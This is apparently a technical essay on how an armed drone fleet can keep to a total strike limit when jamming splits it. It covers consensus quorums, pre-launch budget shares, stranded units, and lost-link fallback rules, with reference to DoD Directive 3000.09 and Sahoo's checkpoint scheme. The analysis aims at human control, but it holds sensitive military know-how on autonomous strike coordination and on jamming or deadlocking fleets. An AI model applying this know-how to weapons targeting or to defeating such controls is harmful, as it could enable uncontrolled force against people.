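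In Raft, the machines elect a leader from among themselves. Suppose drone 7 asks the leader for a unit. The leader adds the request to its log and sends the entry to the other drones, which store and acknowledge it. When five of the eight drones, including the leader, have stored the entry, it is final and the leader tells drone 7 to go ahead. If the leader crashes, the remaining drones elect another, which also takes five votes.

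In a fleet of eight drones, the quorum is five, meaning five members must agree before a decision counts. Any two groups of five have at least two members in common, so two groups can't both approve the use of the last unit. The overlap also ensures that each final entry is in the log of at least one voter in every election, and Raft's rules don't let a drone win if its log is missing a final entry.

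A fleet needs 2f + 1 members to keep reaching agreement after f crashes, because the f + 1 survivors must still be a majority of the original fleet. A fleet of seven drones can therefore survive three crashes. Adding an eighth drone doesn't raise that limit, because the quorum rises from four to five.

A fleet in which up to f members may lie needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement. *Wireless Streamlet* (2026), a consensus design for small wireless devices, has the same condition. In a fleet of n members, the faulty ones may stay silent, so the fleet can't wait for more than n − f answers. Any two groups of n − f members have at least n − 2f members in common. At least one of these must be honest, so n − 2f must be greater than f, and n must be at least 3f + 1. Eight drones can therefore tolerate only two lying members, though they can tolerate three crashes. Signatures don't remove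 the risk of false reports, because a captured drone can sign its own.

Protection against liars also takes more messages. In a group of eight drones using Raft, the leader sends seven messages and receives seven acknowledgements for each entry. Procedures that tolerate liars usually have every member send its vote to every other member, so eight drones need 56 messages per round of voting if each message goes to one recipient. Radio reduces the number of transmissions because one broadcast can reach everyone, but the drones have to take turns on the same channel.

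In *Asynchronous BFT Consensus Made Wireless*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how many messages each node sends in one component of consensus, where every node sends a proposal that the others must confirm. Over a wired network, each node sends 119 messages in a group of eight and 495 in a group of 16. Radio broadcasts reduce these numbers to 17 and 33. Liu and colleagues reduced them to 3 for both group sizes by combining messages, although each message then has to carry more.

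### How much loss consensus can take

Consensus procedures can cope with missing messages, but they slow down. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Consensus Network*, tested Raft with a leader and six followers, two of which had crashed. Each link had a delay of 0.1 seconds, so one attempt took about 0.2 seconds. Delays rose sharply when only 5 percent of messages went missing. Raft makes entries final in order, so one failed attempt also delays the entries behind it. But the test had 60 new entries arriving every second, and a fleet that strikes every few seconds would have a much shorter queue.

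The 60 percent delivery rate from the outdoor flights allows a rough estimate for eight drones. A follower's acknowledgement reaches the leader only if the leader's request and the reply both get through. If losses are independent, that happens 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the leader has a 22 percent chance of getting the four acknowledgements it needs from its seven followers on the first attempt. Acknowledgements from earlier attempts still count, so the chance rises to 69 percent after two attempts and 92 percent after three. If each attempt took about a second, most reservations would need only a few seconds. That delay would be tolerable for a strike on a bridge, but perhaps not for shooting down a missile.

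Shortcuts designed for better networks may not help under jamming. *Implementation and Evaluation of Fast Raft for Hierarchical Consensus* (2025) tested a variant of Raft designed to be faster, using cloud computers. It was slightly faster than Raft at low packet loss, but above 4 percent loss its extra steps made it slower.

Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring how long agreement takes on the kind of radio a small drone might carry. They ran consensus that tolerates nodes that send false messages on long-range, low-power LoRa radios, with four nodes in one test and 16 in another. They report a saving of 9.8 seconds, or 35.5 percent, which implies that the broadcast step alone took about 28 seconds before the improvement and 18 seconds after it. In 28 seconds, 100 drones that each fire every 30 seconds would together fire about 93 times. Faster radios should need much less time, but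 these tests don't show how much less.

There is less evidence for flying drones. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling groups of robots and found that 8 percent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 percent had flown more than three drones outdoors. Their own drones checked for collisions but did not run a consensus procedure. They first considered a centralised design, but it was too unreliable over radios small enough for the drones to carry. A fleet's account kept on one machine could have the same problem. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) argues that full consensus often takes more bandwidth than low-power drone radios have, and uses a simpler vote to confirm targets.

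### SwarmRaft

*SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) adapts Raft for drones so that they can agree on where each one is when satellite navigation fails or an attacker forges its signals. Each drone estimates its own position, measures its distance to the others, and sends both to an elected leader. The leader checks whether the reported positions match the measured distances. If drone 3 reports a position that doesn't match the distances its neighbours measured, the leader recalculates the position from those distances and sends the result to the whole group.

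Dev and colleagues tested this in a Python simulation with 3 to 17 drones and up to eight false positions. Their main comparison ran 10,000 trials, using the smallest group with an honest majority for each number of false positions. The average error of the recovered positions fell from about 19 metres in the smallest group to 0.28 metres in the largest. A larger group gives the leader more honest distances to work with.

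The simulation assumes that only the navigation sensors can be wrong and that the computers and radios work correctly, so 2f + 1 drones are enough despite some false positions. It also assumes that every drone can reach every other drone on time in each round, so it does not test what happens when jamming splits the group.

Agreement on positions is also easier than agreement on strikes, because neighbours can measure where a drone is but may have no way to measure how often it has fired. A wrong position can be corrected a moment later, whereas a strike approved by mistake cannot be undone. SwarmRaft shows that a Raft-style leader can coordinate a simulated group of drones, but it does not show that the group would stay within a fleet limit.

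### Five drones on one side, three on the other

Suppose jamming splits the eight drones into groups of five and three just after launch. This is a partition, in which drones can still communicate within their own group but not with the other group. Each drone has a cap of 5 units, and the fleet limit is 25.

If each group counts only the strikes reported to it, the five drones can use 25 units and the three can use 15. Together they can use 40, which is what the per-drone caps would allow without a fleet limit.

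The later the fleet splits, the less it can exceed its limit, because fewer units remain. If R units remain when the fleet splits into g groups, and each group treats all R as its own, the groups can together use up to g × R units, subject to their caps. They can therefore exceed the limit by at most (g − 1) × R. If 2 units remain when the eight drones split into two groups, they can exceed the limit by at most 2.

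A majority rule prevents the overshoot. The five drones are a majority of eight, so they can keep approving strikes up to the full 25 units. The three can't approve any, even if they are near the target. If the old leader is among the three, it may not detect at first that it has lost its majority. It still can't finalise a reservation, so the drones must wait for a final entry and not act on the leader's first reply.

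The five also have to allow for any unit that one of the three drones reserved before the split and may have used. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe this problem for software agents. In their example, two agents each have a budget of one payment. One sends its payment but gets no reply, so its controller assumes it has failed and returns the unit. The other agent, which has already made its own payment, spends the returned unit. Then the first payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep an uncertain unit charged until there is proof of what happened. They tested it with a model checker and by crashing two processes that shared a database, but not on drones.

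If the fleet splits four and four, neither group has the five votes it needs to strike. A ninth vote at the command post would break the tie in favour of whichever group can still reach it, but it would not help if neither group can reach it or if the fleet splits into three groups of similar size.

Losses can cause the same deadlock without any jamming. If the enemy shoots down four of the eight drones, the other four can't reach a quorum even if they can all communicate. One-way attack drones also cause this problem because each strike destroys a voter. To avoid it, the fleet can agree on a shorter list of members while it still has a majority. Once five drones have agreed to count only themselves, three votes are enough. Three drones on the other side of a partition still have the old list of eight, so they would need five votes to shorten it. The fleet can also give votes only to relay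 drones and ground stations, which don't destroy themselves.

### Why better software can't remove the choice

The majority rule keeps the total within the limit by stopping some working drones. Counting separately leaves every drone able to act but lets the total exceed the limit. The CAP theorem, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, shows that a network service can't avoid this kind of trade-off, because during a partition it can't both keep its record consistent and answer every request.

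Zhu and Wang make the corresponding argument for budgets. Suppose one unit of the budget remains when the fleet splits into two groups. Either group should be able to use the unit if the other has no targets. But neither can tell whether the other has targets, because it receives the same messages either way. A rule that lets each group strike when the other has no targets will therefore also let both strike when both have targets, even though only one unit remains. A group can act safely alone only if it has units that the other group can't use, so the fleet must divide the limit before the link fails.

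A related result is the coordinated-attack problem, which computer scientists have discussed since the 1970s. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but their messengers have to cross a valley held by the enemy. The first general proposes dawn and needs an answer before attacking. The second general answers, but then needs to know that the answer arrived. Sending more messages doesn't help. If some fixed exchange of messages were enough, there would be a shortest one. Its last message might not arrive, and the plan would still have to work, so that message would be unnecessary. An even shorter exchange would then be enough, which is a contradiction.

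For a fleet, this means a commander and a drone on a bad link can never both be certain that they agree on a change of orders. If the commander sends an order to stop and gets no reply, the drone may have stopped or may never have received the order.

Handing over units is easier, because the two sides don't have to act together. The three drones can subtract one unit from their own account and then tell the five they may use it. If that message doesn't arrive, one permitted strike goes unused, but the total stays within the limit.

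Even without a partition, agreement is not guaranteed. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no procedure without a random element can guarantee that the others will ever reach a decision. The machines can't tell a crashed member from a slow one. Raft gives priority to safety, so it never finalises conflicting entries, but it may keep holding elections without result until messages arrive on time again. The procedures that Liu and colleagues tested use random choices instead, but they still assume that every message between honest nodes arrives eventually, which may not be true if the fleet never escapes a jammer.

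### How long a jammer can delay agreement

A jammer with a limited battery can only delay agreement for so long. Gilbert, Guerraoui and Newport (2006), in *Of Malicious Nodes and Suspicious Sensors*, analyse a three-player game in which Alice and Bob want to exchange information by radio and Collin wants to stop them. Whenever Collin broadcasts in the same round as one of them, he can destroy the message or replace it with his own. He can broadcast at most β times, but Alice and Bob don't know β and can't tell genuine messages from fake ones.

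If Collin can make β broadcasts, he can delay them by 2β rounds, or two rounds per broadcast, plus a smaller number that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible messages. If a round takes 8 milliseconds, as on the radios of McManus and colleagues, a jammer with enough power for 10,000 broadcasts could delay an exchange by nearly three minutes.

*Of malicious motes and suspicious sensors* (2008), a fuller version by the same three researchers, extends the result to larger groups. Agreeing on a yes-or-no question takes 2β rounds plus a further number proportional to t, the number of machines that may crash. For eight drones, the jammer would usually cause nearly all of the delay.

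The result applies to a small device within range of everyone it disrupts. A jammer on a truck with a generator has no practical limit on β, so it can block agreement for as long as the drones stay within its range. An enemy could also save power by jamming only at important moments or by aiming at the leader.

### Staying in contact

The countermeasures used in Ukraine differ in how much they help a fleet keep a common count. An optical fibre connects a drone to its operator but not to the other drones, so the account has to be on the ground, where operators can connect their stations by cable. This suits a central account well, but if the fibre breaks, the drone is usually out of contact for the rest of its flight, whereas a jammed radio link can recover.

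Frequency hopping can protect the links between drones as well as the link to an operator. The radios of McManus and colleagues use a related technique, spreading each signal over a wider band so that interference on part of it does less damage. In outdoor trials, their drones worked together to locate a source of interference. A fleet could use the estimated location to fly around the jammer or move its relays.

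Mesh radios help most with a shared count because they can pass messages around a gap. In the TETCOS simulation, ten of the 14 drones were outside the jammer's circle. That majority could have kept an exact count, while the four inside would have had to hold fire. Each extra relay adds only about 6 milliseconds of delay if the radios are as fast as those of McManus and colleagues.

If Meier of Auterion is right that a link between nearby drones is much harder to jam than a link to a distant operator, a fleet should give most of its votes to drones that fly close together. The drones could then stay within their limit after losing contact with the command post. But they couldn't request more units from the commander, and a fleet that stays close together can't cover as much ground.

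## Dividing the limit into shares before launch

The commander of the eight drones can avoid the need for a common count by dividing the fleet limit of 25 units among them before take-off. Each drone gets a share that only it may use, and it can do so without contacting the others. Equal shares are 25 ÷ 8, or 3.125 units each. If no drone exceeds its share, the fleet can't exceed 25 units, regardless of jamming.

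In the five-three split, the five drones could spend 15.625 units and the three could spend 9.375. Both groups could keep working, whereas the majority rule would stop the three, and their total can't reach the 40 units that separate counting allows. Shares also limit spending on a common trigger, so if all eight drones accept the same false report, they may use up all 25 units on it, but no more. The drawback is that the five can't use whatever the three don't need.

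Shares also have to suit the size of the actions. Strikes come in whole numbers, so if eight drones split 25 units equally, each has 3.125 but can make only 3 strikes, and the fleet makes 24 unless the commander gives one drone a fourth. The problem is worse when strikes are scored by their effect. If a strike on a bridge counts as 4 units, no drone has a large enough share to attack it, even though the fleet has 25.

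### How databases came to use shares

Shares of this kind go back at least to O'Neil's 1986 paper *The Escrow Transactional Method*, which addressed delays in busy databases. If many users change one number, such as the stock of a product, and the software locks it for each user in turn, everybody else has to wait. O'Neil's method sets aside only the quantity that one user needs and leaves the rest available, much like a reservation in the purchasing agents' account.

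O'Neil compares the method to a company closing a deal on several continents over unreliable links. An escrow officer withdraws the money for that deal, so the company can keep using its other funds. If a link fails, the officer holds the money until it is clear that the other side could not have completed the deal in good faith. O'Neil designed the method for a single database and left databases with copies in several places for later research.

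*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) applies a similar idea to separate sites. In one example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each, and at least 100 of the 160 must stay on the ground in case of an attack. If each base must keep at least 50, either can send out 30 without consulting the other. The rule sets a minimum number of aircraft on the ground rather than a maximum number of strikes, but it works the same way because it divides 60 permitted departures into two shares of 30.

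The bases can change these minimums later, as long as one base raises its minimum before the other lowers its own. Suppose one base wants to send out 5 more aircraft. It asks the other base to raise its minimum from 50 to 55. The other base may refuse. If it agrees, it raises its minimum and then sends a message, and the first base lowers its own minimum to 45 only after receiving that message. If the message never arrives, the minimums add up to 105, and 5 aircraft stay on the ground needlessly. If the first base lowered its minimum first, the minimums would add up to 95 for a while, and the bases could fall below the 100 aircraft they need.

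The bases can use any formula to decide how much to move. In one of Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina's examples, two bases have 61 and 57 aircraft, which is 18 more than the minimum, and each base is allowed 9 of the spare aircraft. A poor formula may leave aircraft idle at a base where pilots need them, but it can't take the total below the minimum.

Their messages contain the change ("5 more") instead of the new minimum, so they can arrive in any order. But the receiver adds up the changes, so if it counted the same message twice, it would loosen its limit twice. Drones on a jammed link would resend messages constantly, so they would have to number each message and ignore repeats.

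*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a later design, the bounded counter, which handles repeated messages by itself. Each site keeps a table of how many units every site has given away and spent. A site changes only its own entries, and these only go up. When two sites make contact, they compare tables and keep the higher number for each entry, so a message that arrives late, twice or out of order does no harm.

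In the paper's example, a site starts with 30 units, gives 10 to each of two other sites and spends 5, so it has 5 left. Its record of what it has spent and given away is always up to date, but may not yet include units that another site has sent it. The recorded balance can therefore be too low but never too high, so an error won't lead the site to spend more than it has.

A site that runs low requests half the difference between its supply and that of a better-supplied site. For example, a drone with 1 unit requests 2 from a drone with 5, and both end up with 3. In these background transfers, the donor never sends more than half of what it has. Each request also includes the total that the donor has already sent, so a donor that receives the same request twice doesn't send the units twice.

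Balegas and colleagues tested bounded counters on database servers in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe. They started a counter at 6,000 and let clients count it down. With an ordinary counter, which each client read before subtracting, the clients overshot the limit, and the overshoot grew with the number of clients. They never overshot it with the bounded counter. Most operations finished without waiting for another data centre, but some had to wait while their site fetched more units, and these waits became more frequent towards the end. A fleet that transfers units between platforms would therefore need its radios most when it is close to the limit.

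If a drone is lost, the others can't safely reuse what was left of its share, because it may have struck after its last message. That strike counts against the limit even if nobody has a record of it. When a data centre fails for good, the others can look up the units it had left and reuse them, because a database entry lost with it no longer counts.

### When nobody knows whether a drone has struck

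The last section gave Zhu and Wang's argument that two isolated groups can't both have access to one undivided unit without sometimes using it twice. Their proof applies even if nothing crashes and every record is intact. Random choice doesn't help, because if each group approves a strike some of the time, both will sometimes approve. If the limit is divided into exclusive shares, a unit in transit between two drones when the link fails is available to neither until they settle the transfer.

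Even exclusive shares aren't enough if the commander takes units back too early. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent hands to its sub-agents add up to no more than its own, and they report no breaches of this rule in tests with software agents. Zhu and Wang's payment example obeys the rule at every step and still produces three payments on a budget of two. With drones, it would go like this:

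| Event | Strikes on the commander's record | Actual strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Drones A and B get 1 unit each | 0 | 0 |
| Drone B strikes | 1 | 1 |
| Drone A releases a slow weapon, and its report is lost | 1 | 1 |
| The commander gives up on drone A and gives its unit to drone B | 1 | 1 |
| Drone B strikes again | 2 | 2 |
| Drone A's weapon hits | 2 | 3 |

Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a drone that never fired and a drone whose report got lost look the same to the commander at any deadline.

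Zhu and Wang's rule is to keep uncertain units charged, so their accounts put every unit in exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total issued

Of the eight drones' 25 units, 9 might be available, 1 in transit, 1 reserved, 2 uncertain and 12 spent. If the commander saw only "12 spent of 25", 13 would appear to be free.

After a crash, a reserved unit can go back into the drone's share if the drone's own records prove that it never sent the release command, but an uncertain unit can go back only with proof from the device that carries out the action. The drone therefore has to mark the unit as uncertain, and save that entry, before it sends the command. If it loses power between the two steps, it wastes one unit. If it sent the command first, it could strike, lose power and restart with no record of the strike.

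For a payment, the proof comes from the payment service, which confirms either that the payment was made or that it never accepted the request and will refuse it from now on. To enforce that refusal, Zhu and Wang attach a version number to each share, and the service rejects new requests with an old number. This can't cancel a request the service has already accepted.

Weapons don't fit this part of the scheme well. The payment service stays online when an agent crashes, but a drone's weapon-release computer is on the drone, so jamming cuts off both at once. The commander then can't send the computer a new version number or query it about what happened. The drone's units have to stay charged unless someone saw it go down with its weapons still on board, or it returns and the crew can count them. The commander can also write the units off permanently. In Zhu and Wang's design, a late report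 that nothing happened then changes the history but doesn't free the units.

### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within the limit, but only under assumptions that a fleet would have to meet:

- Every action passes through the device that checks the shares, with no other way to trigger it.
- No action uses more than the amount reserved for it.
- The records survive crashes, and nobody can forge a share.
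- Reports that an action did or didn't happen are true.

The proof holds even if the targeting software makes errors or is hostile, but it doesn't cover an enemy who captures a drone and rewrites the software that tracks its budget. It also covers only one budget at a time. If two commanders each issue 25 units for what was meant to be a single limit of 25, both sets of accounts balance, but the drones can make 50 strikes.

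The tests covered much less than the proof. The researchers used a model checker, which tries every possible order of events in a simplified system. With two units and two participants, it checked 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. They also ran ten scenarios on real databases and killed the programs nine times, at points such as just before and just after saving a record. A separate checking program found no violation in any of the scenarios. When the researchers put back the refund after a timeout, it found the overspending.

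These results make a simple design mistake less likely. However, the database tests didn't cover transfers of units between separate stores, which drones would do by radio. No language model, radio or weapon was used, and scripted events replaced the agents' decisions.

### What shares cost

Suppose three of the eight drones lose contact before using any of their shares. The commander can't reassign their 3 × 3.125 = 9.375 units, more than a third of the limit, because the drones may be intact behind a jammer and still striking. The other five can therefore use at most 15.625 units, even if the enemy shot down the missing drones in the first minute.

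Units can be stranded like this even when nothing goes wrong. If 20 platforms have 2 units each and only five meet targets, those five can use 10 of the fleet's 40 units. The other 30 are on platforms with nothing to strike. To use all 40, the five platforms would have needed 8 units each, and the commander would have had to identify those platforms before launch.

Those are harsh cases. For a milder one, suppose 20 targets turn up and each is equally likely to appear near any of the eight drones. The fleet has 24 units, more than enough for all of them. But by chance one drone may find five targets and another none, so with 3 units each the fleet can strike only about 17 on average. Leaving aside the cap of 5 on each drone, the averages improve quickly when drones share their units:

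| How the fleet divides 24 units | Units per share | Targets struck on average, out of 20 | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight single drones | 3 | 17.0 | none |
| Four pairs | 6 | 18.5 | within each pair |
| Two groups of four | 12 | 19.6 | within each group |
| One account for all | 24 | 20.0 | across the whole fleet |

Letting pairs of drones share their part of the limit recovers half of what is lost when each drone has its own share, and groups of four recover most of the rest. Groups of four therefore provide nearly all the benefit of a fleet-wide shared limit without requiring all eight drones to stay in contact. Real targets tend to appear in clusters, though, which makes the differences between these arrangements larger.

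### Making better use of the units

**Group shares** suit drones that fly close together, since the links between them are the hardest to jam. Each drone can keep its own share and pass units to a neighbour that runs short, as the sites with bounded counters do, so the group doesn't need to vote on every strike. If jamming breaks up the group, each drone keeps the units it holds, and the total stays within the limit. A group with one common account would be more efficient while its radios worked, but it would need a quorum, and losing a few members could stop the rest from striking.

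**Unequal shares** follow expected demand. The commander might give 5 units to each of the three drones heading for the most targets and 2 to each of the other five. A wrong forecast wastes units but can't cause an overshoot, because the shares still add up to 25. That is why Zhu and Wang accept predictions for setting the shares, as long as the safety of the total doesn't depend on them. However, the drones with the most targets may also face the most air defences. If those three are lost before using any units, the fleet loses 15 units, compared with 9.375 under equal shares.

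**A central reserve** is a part of the limit that the commander holds back at launch. If the limit is 25 units and each of the eight drones gets 2, the drones have 16 and the commander keeps 9. If three drones disappear without spending their units, 6 units are lost and the other five drones can still use 19, compared with 15.625 under equal shares. But if jamming cuts every drone off from the commander, the fleet can use only 16. Zhu and Wang suggest putting small reserves in several places, which makes it less likely that all of them are out of reach. A reserve on a relay drone would be closer to the drones that need it, but the enemy could shoot the relay down.

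The commander can also move units just before an expected loss of contact. If the route takes three drones past a known jammer, they can collect units from the others while they still have a link. This does not reduce safety, but it requires a good guess about where the jammer is and which side of it the targets will be on.

**Expiry** can safely recover stranded units only if the commander allows for errors in the drones' clocks. Each drone might have 3 units that are valid until 2 a.m., after which the commander gives the unspent ones to another drone. If the first drone's clock is a minute slow, it will treat its units as valid for a minute longer than the commander does, and both drones could spend the same unit. To prevent this, the commander can wait a little longer than the largest possible clock error before reassigning units. A quartz clock ordinarily drifts about a second or two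 a day, but a computer that restarts with the wrong time, or takes its time from forged satellite signals, could be hours off.

Accurate clocks still wouldn't make reissuing safe. A weapon released at 1:59 may hit at 2:05, and the deadline doesn't stop it. The commander also doesn't know how many units a silent drone used before 2 a.m. It could have used all 3, leaving none to reissue. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, too, an expiry date never frees a unit whose use is uncertain. The deadline does set the time when a silent drone has to stop releasing weapons, which could matter a great deal if a ceasefire starts at 3 a.m.

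Expiry dates are more useful if the commander hands out fewer units at a time. If each drone gets 1 unit an hour for three hours, three drones that vanish in the first hour take only 3 units with them, and the commander can give the 6 they would have received later to other drones. But an intact drone that jamming cuts off in the first hour has just 1 unit for the rest of its flight. A central reserve has the same trade-off, because an isolated drone can't receive the units that the commander has held back.

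I expect most fleets to combine these methods, with modest individual shares, transfers within small groups and a reserve to cover errors in the plan. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on armed drones, and the best proportions would depend on how often drones lose contact and how unevenly targets appear.

### Per-platform caps that add up

A cap of 3 units on each of the eight drones divides a total of 24 units equally among them. Per-platform caps can therefore enforce a fleet limit soundly, but they must meet two conditions.

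The caps have to come out of a fixed total. If the commander adds a ninth drone, its units must come from the other eight or from a reserve. An order that "each drone may strike three times" doesn't meet this condition, because the total grows with every drone that receives it. Planners that create other planners must also share a fixed total. If the first of the thirteen planners has to divide its own 5 units among its successors, all thirteen together can order 5 strikes instead of 65.

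The other condition is that nobody can copy a share. Khan built a software library to enforce this in the programming language Rust. A program that tries to duplicate a budget, or to use one after handing it over, won't compile. A program may lose a budget, but then it can only spend less. The protection covers only a single program, and a drone fleet runs many. If a technician sets up a replacement drone from a backup of drone 4, both drones have drone 4's share. If drone 4 restarts from an old backup of its own, it can spend the same units again.

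In Zhu and Wang's design, a transfer of units carries a signature, a unique number and the name of one recipient, so a second copy has no effect. They suggest protecting against old backups by tying the records to something that can't go backwards, such as a hardware counter. Groups that meet again after jamming also need to avoid counting the same units twice when they add up what they have left. If two relay drones both report that drone 3 has 2 units, the fleet should count 2 units, not 4. A bounded counter avoids this mistake because it lists units by owner instead of adding up reports.

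When a drone lands to rearm, the crew has to take its next load from the same total. Likewise, a replacement for a drone that has vanished can carry units from the reserve or from drones still in contact, but not the units the missing drone took.

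## Rules for platforms that have lost contact

A drone cut off by jamming still has fuel, weapons and a share of the fleet limit. Once it can no longer reach the other drones or its commander, it follows a fallback rule. The commander has to choose this rule before launch because a new one may not get through later.

Suppose the eight drones have shares of 3 units each, which add up to 24 of the 25 units the commander allows. Each drone has its cap of 5 units and carries eight munitions. After every drone has struck once, jamming cuts off three of them. The fleet has used 8 units, and the five drones still in contact can use 10 more. The highest possible total depends on the rule the other three follow.

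| Fallback rule for the three drones | Strikes they can still make | Highest fleet total |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all force | 0 | 18 |
| Take only reversible actions | 0 | 18 |
| Continue within the remaining share | 6 | 24 |
| Engage only targets approved earlier | 12 | 30 |
| Carry on unrestricted | 21 | 39 |

**Stopping all force** is the safest rule for limiting the fleet's total use of force, but the drones then stop attacking wherever the enemy jams their communications, which is probably near whatever the enemy most wants to protect. A one-way attack drone may also be unable to land, in which case it has to crash somewhere harmless.

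Allowing drones that have lost contact to take only reversible actions keeps the fleet's total just as low and leaves them somewhat useful. They can keep watching the target, relay messages or fly in search of a signal.

**Continuing within the share** lets the drones finish part of the mission without breaking the limit. But a share restricts only the number of strikes, not their targets. In the Swarm Forge trial, people rejected the proposals to attack white pickups, which they could not have done for a drone that had lost contact.

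**Engaging only approved targets** deals with that problem because a person has chosen each target, but it doesn't limit how many weapons the drones use. The 12 in the table assumes that each of the three drones may use the 4 units left under its cap. If all three carry the same list, they may all hit the same radar. Approvals of mobile targets can also go out of date, since a truck may have driven into a village an hour after it was approved. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, and a drone that has lost contact can detect this only with its own sensors.

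Letting platforms carry on unrestricted after they lose contact gives the enemy the least reason to jam them, but then only their ammunition limits how many actions they can take in total. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut flew this way from the start.

The rules work better together. A drone could strike only approved targets, only within its share, and only until a set time. After that, it would switch to reversible actions. The fleet total would stay at 24 or below, and each strike would be on a target that a person had picked.

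### When a link counts as lost

Published lost-link procedures for drones mostly cover flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants a drone that loses its link to behave predictably, so its operator plans the route in advance and the drone broadcasts transponder code 7400 to alert controllers. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots, let the owner choose a response such as returning home or landing. A crew must command each weapon release on a remotely operated drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, so losing the link also stops its strikes, but an autonomous drone needs a separate rule for its weapons.

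A platform also needs a rule for how long to wait before treating contact as lost. By default, ArduPilot waits 5 seconds without a signal from the ground station, and PX4 waits 10. Ground stations usually send that signal once a second. If losses were independent, a drone with the 40 percent message loss that Phillips and colleagues measured outdoors would miss five signals in a row about 22 times an hour, but ten in a row only about once in four hours. With the shorter wait, it would repeatedly break off its mission while the link was still working.

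A reliable stop rule can also let the commander reassign some of the units held by drones that have lost contact. Suppose the commander stops sending permission to strike after 10 seconds without a report from a drone, and the drone holds fire after 10 seconds without permission. If its weapon-release computer also enforces a 30-second gap between strikes, the drone can make at most one strike that the commander doesn't know about. The three drones had 6 units left, so the commander can count 3 as used and give the other 3 to the drones still in contact. If the three drones were allowed to continue within their shares, the commander would have to count all 6 as used.

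### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, once set an explicit fallback rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that such a weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose and engage new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". This was the approved-targets rule, and it did not limit the number of strikes.

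The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the 2012 version's specific instruction for designers of semi-autonomous drones to plan for a lost link. The effect of this change is limited because a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets still generally needs approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. That requirement covers a drone designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link, which would also have needed senior approval under the 2012 version.

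A more general rule still requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost contact can't get that input, so it may continue within those limits but must stop once it is outside them. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the new version dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person, so planning software on a nearby relay drone can't supply the missing input.

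The directive also lists jamming among the causes of failure and tells designers to minimise the consequences, but adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". American policy therefore doesn't require platforms to stop all use of force. It also doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the belief that it does a myth. Neither version of the directive limits a fleet's total actions.

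The text may soon change. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Blycha and colleagues date the order to 5 June and give a 90-day deadline. Writing in November, they found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had complied, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

### Air-defence crews on their own

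Air-defence units have faced this problem for decades, because a crew may have to decide whether to fire while its links are down. In US doctrine, commanders set one of three weapons-control states. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

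A unit that loses all communication with higher headquarters enters what the doctrine calls autonomous operation, in which the unit's own commander takes full responsibility for its weapons. This works because a trained person is at the launcher, but a drone has nobody on board to take over.

A fleet could still adopt the three states, as long as losing contact never moves a drone to a less restrictive one. But the states restrict which targets a unit may engage, not how many missiles it may fire, so each drone would also need a share of the fleet's missile limit.

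A Patriot battery that was partly cut off from its battalion shot down a British Tornado in 2003, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so it reached the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew mistook the jet for a missile homing in on radar and fired in self-defence, which even "weapons hold" would have permitted. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the jet as friendly.

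### Sahoo's missed checkpoint

Sahoo's framework for military AI agents, the source of the collective budget, also limits what agents may do when they lose contact. At regular checkpoints, each agent sends a short summary of what it believes, what it has committed to and what it plans to do next, and a person confirms it. An agent that misses a checkpoint may take only conservative, reversible actions until contact is restored. The same limit applies if the person can't confirm that they understand the summary, so a drone with a working radio can still be restricted because its supervisor is overloaded.

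In Sahoo's scenario with eight drones, checkpoints are 15 minutes apart, so a drone that loses contact just after one can keep striking for almost 15 minutes. At one strike every 30 seconds, that would be about 30 strikes. A cap or a share of the fleet's limit therefore has to restrict the total number of strikes until the lost-contact rule applies.

"Reversible" is also hard to define. In the same scenario, one drone uses part of its irreversibility budget by changing position and transmitting data, so a strict reading of the term would stop a drone from moving to find a better signal. Sahoo doesn't give the score at which an action stops being reversible.

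The restrictions can tighten the longer a drone is out of contact. The score for the quality of human control is the lowest of six measures, one of which falls with the time since the last checkpoint. If the commander sets that measure to reach zero after 60 minutes, the score is below 0.4 after 36 minutes, and the drone may only protect itself and hold its position. After 48 minutes the score is below 0.2, and the drone switches to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. The drone can track the time itself, but the software that enforces the restrictions has to be on board.

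Another of the six measures is the fraction of drones that respond correctly to the commander. If three of eight lose contact, the fraction is 0.625, which is below Sahoo's alert level of 0.7. If four lose contact, it is 0.5, and the overall score can't be higher than that. The four drones still in contact would then also be limited to reversible actions because the other drones' radios were jammed.

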